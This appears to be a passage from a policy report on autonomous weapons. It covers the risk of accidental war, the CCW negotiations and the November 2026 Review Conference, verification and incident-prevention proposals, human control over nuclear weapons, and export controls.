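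The attack on Khmeimim could have caused trouble of this kind. Russia and Turkey supported opposite sides in Syria, and Turkey had shot down a Russian jet just over two years earlier. Russia traced the drones to a part of Idlib province where, according to Interfax, it held Turkey responsible for enforcing a ceasefire among armed groups. TASS reported that Vladimir Putin called the attack a provocation meant to destroy earlier agreements, but said those behind it "were not Turks".

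Putin had spoken to Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, according to Arab News' *Putin says he knows who was behind attack on Russia’s Syria bases* (2018). Russia's defence ministry asked Turkey to set up more observation posts. Russia later said it had killed the attackers with guided artillery, though it did not name their group. A previously unknown organisation claimed responsibility, but The War Zone's *Russia Says it Blew Up Terrorists Behind Syria Drone Attacks* found no independent confirmation.

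Restraint was easier because the drones had reportedly done no damage, the two presidents wanted to preserve their agreements, and they had time to talk. If the attack had killed forty Russian airmen, Putin might have found it harder to accept Turkey's assurances. His government was less careful about accusing other countries. It hinted at American help within days and then suggested that the explosives might have come from Ukraine. In October it directly accused the United States of helping to coordinate the attack. DFRLab found no concrete evidence for the January claims and doubted that the militants had needed foreign help.

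A group can set two states fighting without hiding its identity. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Two weeks later India struck targets inside Pakistan, and the two nuclear powers fought for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. The gunmen may or may not have wanted this, but an attack with rifles was enough to cause it because India already believed that Pakistan supported such groups. An anonymous drone attack would have left India with less evidence about the attackers, but India would probably have had just as much reason to suspect Pakistan.

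## Which rules and safeguards could lower the risk?

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and the governments that have discussed these weapons at the UN since 2014 accept this. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the main duties of attackers are to distinguish between civilians and combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and take feasible precautions to protect them.

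Suppose a crew sends a drone to search 20 square kilometres of farmland for enemy artillery trucks. Under the rule of distinction, the crew may attack only military targets, so it needs good reason to think the software can tell an artillery truck from a grain lorry. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and that judgement can change if a truck stops outside a school. Precautions include picking an hour when few people are in the fields, and cancelling the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. If the crew has no link to the drone, it can't cancel the attack and has to make all these judgements before launch, without having seen the truck.

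Governments disagree about how much the crew must know at that point. Reuters (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, think existing law is sufficient. In their view, it already prohibits using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers against either group, even if no treaty mentions software. Supporters of a treaty reply that states can accept the same rule but apply it very differently. One army might only require knowing the type of target and the area, while another might require a person to assess each attack. Austria warned in September 2026 that having many national interpretations could undermine the law.

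Both sides are arguing mainly about civilians. The laws of war do much less to prevent a destabilising first strike, because bombers, missile launchers and warning radars are legitimate military targets in wartime. A drone that destroyed only those targets could comply with every rule above and still bring two nuclear powers closer to war.

### The expert group's text

The CCW dates from 1980 and has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

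A week later, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the states had agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons after years of failing to, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described them as combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The states also agreed that users need control and human judgment to comply with the law, that people must be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, and that humans remain accountable.

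Several delegations regretted omissions from the group's final text. Brazil pointed out that every previous draft had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability. Norway had wanted the text to require a person to authorise important changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The text also did not recognise a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. That is probably the most serious omission for the risk of accidental war, because two swarms reacting to each other could have such effects.

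Some of the cuts came from arguments over single words. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that he removed one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. RBC-Ukraine reports that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours editing the draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike.

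States have also long disagreed about the word "lethal". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and several others want to keep it, while states such as Brazil, Ireland and Switzerland think it unnecessary because the laws of war don't distinguish between lethal and non-lethal weapons. On a narrow reading, a drone built to destroy an unoccupied radar station might not count as lethal, even though destroying the radar could be the first attack of a war.

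### The vote in October and the conference in November

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records 164 votes in favour in 2023, with Russia and India against and China and Israel abstaining. That first resolution mostly asked for a report on states' views. By December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted by 164 votes to 6, asked the experts to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The resolutions have become more demanding without gaining supporters, and they aren't binding.

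The CCW's Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, was responsible for the decision. At the preparatory meeting in September, states had said what they wanted from the conference.

| | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies, with subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| Russia | A new round of expert discussions; no convincing case for new limits; each state should choose its own form of human control |
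| Israel | Further discussion, without treating the agreed text as a step towards any particular kind of instrument |
| China | Continued development of rules, under a mandate acceptable to all |
| India | More time for deliberation, no stigma on new technology and no parallel sets of rules |
| Treaty supporters, including Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico | Immediate negotiations on an instrument, which most of them wanted to be binding |
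| Red Cross | Negotiations on a binding protocol that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people |

Russia delayed the opening session by demanding that observers speak only at the end. No other state backed it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which also reports an American plan to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines. Seven countries instead proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise under which the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

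News reports differ on who prevented a stronger result. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, mentions complaints that the talks were obstructed, largely by Russia. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia deliberately dragged out the talks while the Americans looked for a statement everyone could accept, according to RBC-Ukraine and The Insider.

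These accounts are compatible. Russia caused most of the delay, but the United States did not want binding rules either, so greater Russian cooperation would probably not have led to a mandate for a treaty.

Reports conflict on what France and Germany wanted. The Guardian lists both among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, includes them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Their September statements don't fully support either version. France said it could accept a mandate to negotiate but would work with others on one that had consensus, and Germany spoke of a "meaningful instrument" without calling for a binding one.

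The Guardian counts China among the states that supported a new protocol or were ready to. This is plausible because China defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that a ban based on its definition would cover few real weapons.

### A treaty without the main military powers?

Supporters could stop waiting for consensus. Article 8 of the CCW allows a majority of its parties to call a conference, open to all states, on a new protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, counted 66 of the 128 parties as ready to negotiate, a narrow majority. Supporters could also negotiate outside the convention, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. Human Rights Watch (2026) and its partners wanted the conference to allow one year for a protocol.

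In September, Singapore raised the main objection to moving quickly, arguing that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build and use these weapons. The ban on anti-personnel mines gives each side some evidence. Far fewer states lay these mines now than in the early 1990s, even though the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it after Russia invaded Ukraine, because they felt threatened. States could likewise keep to a treaty on autonomous weapons only until they expect to need the weapons.

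### Limits on what a machine may attack

In August, the ICRC (2026) proposed two limits for a future treaty. The treaty would ban designing or using autonomous weapons to target people directly, and it would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature". These include tanks, but not a school where soldiers are sleeping. The school may become a military objective through its use, but a sensor cannot easily detect that use.

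The first limit would prohibit the kind of weapon that someone might release in a crowd. The second would have prohibited the Zaporizhzhia attack if a drone's software did choose the propane tanks, because a petrol station is not military by nature. Both would make it harder for a government to claim that such attacks were an acceptable use of new technology.

Neither would stop most of the drone attacks that kill civilians today. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) cites a UN report that attributes more than 80 per cent of Sudan's 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 to drones. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but human operators who select the wrong target can kill just as many people.

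The two limits also offer little protection against a disarming strike. Bombers, submarines and mobile missile launchers are all military by nature, so the limits would still allow autonomous weapons to attack them. To improve crisis stability, states would need a further rule that puts some military targets off limits. The elements under discussion in Geneva were not written for that purpose.

### Can anyone check the software?

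Missiles are large and take months to build, so inspectors can count them. Autonomy is harder to inspect because it depends on software that is hard to see and easy to replace, as the Ukrainian wreckage and the American jets showed. A government would also hesitate to let inspectors read the code, because the inspectors would learn how to defeat the weapon.

One partial solution is to restrict things that people can see. In the 1970s, American and Soviet negotiators told bombers with cruise missiles from other bombers by "functionally related observable differences", which are visible features that affect what an aircraft can do. States could similarly limit the range, payload or number of drones near a border. These limits would reduce the damage from a surprise attack whatever the drones' software did. But they would restrict remotely piloted drones that armies find useful, and a state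 could still hide small drones in trucks.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armed forces record evidence of human control for every strike, such as the sensor image, the time and the operator's approval. To protect military secrets, the state would keep this record and give an international body only its hash, a short code calculated from the data. If somebody later questioned a strike, the state would hand over the record and the body would calculate the hash again. The two hashes would not match if even one pixel had been changed.

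Random checks could make such a system fairly good at detecting violations. If 5 per cent of a state's strikes had no human approval, and inspectors examined 50 strikes at random, they would have a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent, chance of finding at least one violation. This only works if the state registers all its strikes and records them truthfully. A hash can show that nobody has altered a file since registration, but not that the operator took time to examine the target or that the state registered every strike.

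A state could use these records to defend itself against a false accusation, but they would not give its rival much warning of an attack. A government that fears a surprise strike needs to know what its neighbour's drones will do next.

### When two sides' machines meet

Rules about behaviour are easier to check than rules about software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after a series of collisions and near misses between their navies. It barred captains from simulating attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. A captain could see whether a gun was pointing at his ship, so neither navy had to reveal its orders. The agreement also set out signals, and officers from both navies met every year to discuss incidents.

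Michael Horowitz has proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems, most recently in 2026. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), he and Paul Scharre suggested rules for how autonomous craft behave near other forces, markings to identify them, and areas they must not enter. Such an agreement might require drones to keep a minimum distance from foreign ships and to turn away on an agreed signal.

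Rules that prevent ambiguous encounters directly address the danger of an accidental clash. If they prevented nine out of ten of the encounters in the earlier example, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in a month would fall from 45 to about 6 per cent, even with no improvement in the software.

The rules would not help against a government that wants a confrontation. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea despite the agreement. An attacker could also pretend that its first shots were a malfunction, or give its drones the markings of harmless ones. Still, governments may accept the idea more readily than a treaty. In September the United States and India supported exchanges about how states put existing rules into practice, though neither was pressing for immediate negotiations on binding rules.

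If an accident happens, leaders need a quick way to explain it. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Such a channel could help if a drone fires on a warship by mistake, but only if it covers military systems and officials answer. In 2001, American diplomats couldn't reach senior Chinese officials for hours after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, and in 2023 China's defence minister refused a call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

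A message through the channel also has to be believable. Both an honest government and an attacker would say, "It was a software error." An offer to stop all similar drones for 24 hours would be more convincing, because the other side could check whether they stopped.

Signatories of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, promise to test military AI, train its users and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not Russia or China. The declaration may make an ally's weapons more reliable, but it does little to reassure rivals because it isn't binding and includes no inspections.

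### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

Human control of nuclear launches mainly protects against false alarms. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in 2024, but a wider agreement has proved difficult. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it.

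Three of these four had already committed to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, so their votes don't necessarily mean that they plan to automate a launch. The resolution covers much more than the launch decision, including communications systems, which contain much ordinary automation. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes one danger behind the resolution, that false or corrupted data could lead to a hasty decision. A promise that a president will make the launch decision doesn't remove that danger. Leaders would also need warnings from independent sensors and enough time to question them.

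Leaders have more time to decide how to respond if their forces can survive an attack. Shelters like those Russia is building for its bombers help forces survive, and a country can build them without a rival's trust or agreement.

States could also agree to keep autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces and warning radars. In a related agreement, India and Pakistan promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of these every January since 1992, through several crises. The lists cover places such as reactors rather than missile bases, whose locations both sides want to keep secret. An agreement on autonomous weapons could list only sites that are already visible from space.

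A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would take 40 minutes to cross a 100-kilometre buffer around such a site, which is long enough for a phone call. The buffer would not protect against drones already hidden inside it, as Ukraine's were in 2025.

### Export controls and armed groups

Export controls can slow the spread of some autonomous weapons more than others. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of 35 states, apply their strictest rule to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. A Molniya or a small quadcopter is far below that threshold. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers a wider range of weapons, as well as civilian goods with military uses. Both groups decide by consensus, so Russia, which belongs to both, can block changes. China, the largest maker of small drones, belongs to neither.

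The parts of an autonomous weapon are harder to control than the finished weapon. Investigators found a commercial Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage, although the United States had heavily restricted such exports to Russia since 2022. Software can cross a border without a customs declaration. Armenia wanted the CCW experts to address the transfer of autonomous weapons and their diversion to other users, but said in September that the revised draft did not reflect its concerns.

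Controls could still hinder large insurgent groups. If a shortage of drones limits what JNIM and the FLA can do, intercepting shipments of engines, batteries and complete drones reduces the number of attacks, whether a person or software chooses the targets. A cell that needs only one drone can buy it in a shop, so restricting explosives may work better against it. The European Union restricts sales of several chemicals used in homemade bombs and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

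Treaties affect non-state actors mostly through states. The laws of war bind armed groups that are parties to a conflict, and courts can try their members for war crimes. A criminal gang in peacetime is normally subject only to national law, so governments would have to write any international ban into their criminal law. Some armed groups accept limits to protect their reputation. Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation, has persuaded dozens of them to renounce anti-personnel mines in writing, and it could try the same with autonomous weapons that target people. Movements that govern territory and want recognition would be the most likely to agree.

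The UN human rights office warned before the November conference that, without a ban, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people. After the conference, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute said that individuals could already easily buy or even make autonomous weapons. If she is right, a ban on state production comes too late to keep the technology from them. It could still limit the quality of the weapons they get, because a weapon that a group builds itself will usually be less reliable than one that an army has tested for months and then lost, sold or given away.

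These rules are unlikely to restrain a small cell whose members expect to die, so governments have to rely on police work before an attack and physical protection during it, such as nets and interceptors around the most attractive targets. Unlike a jammer, a net can stop a drone whether or not a person is controlling it.
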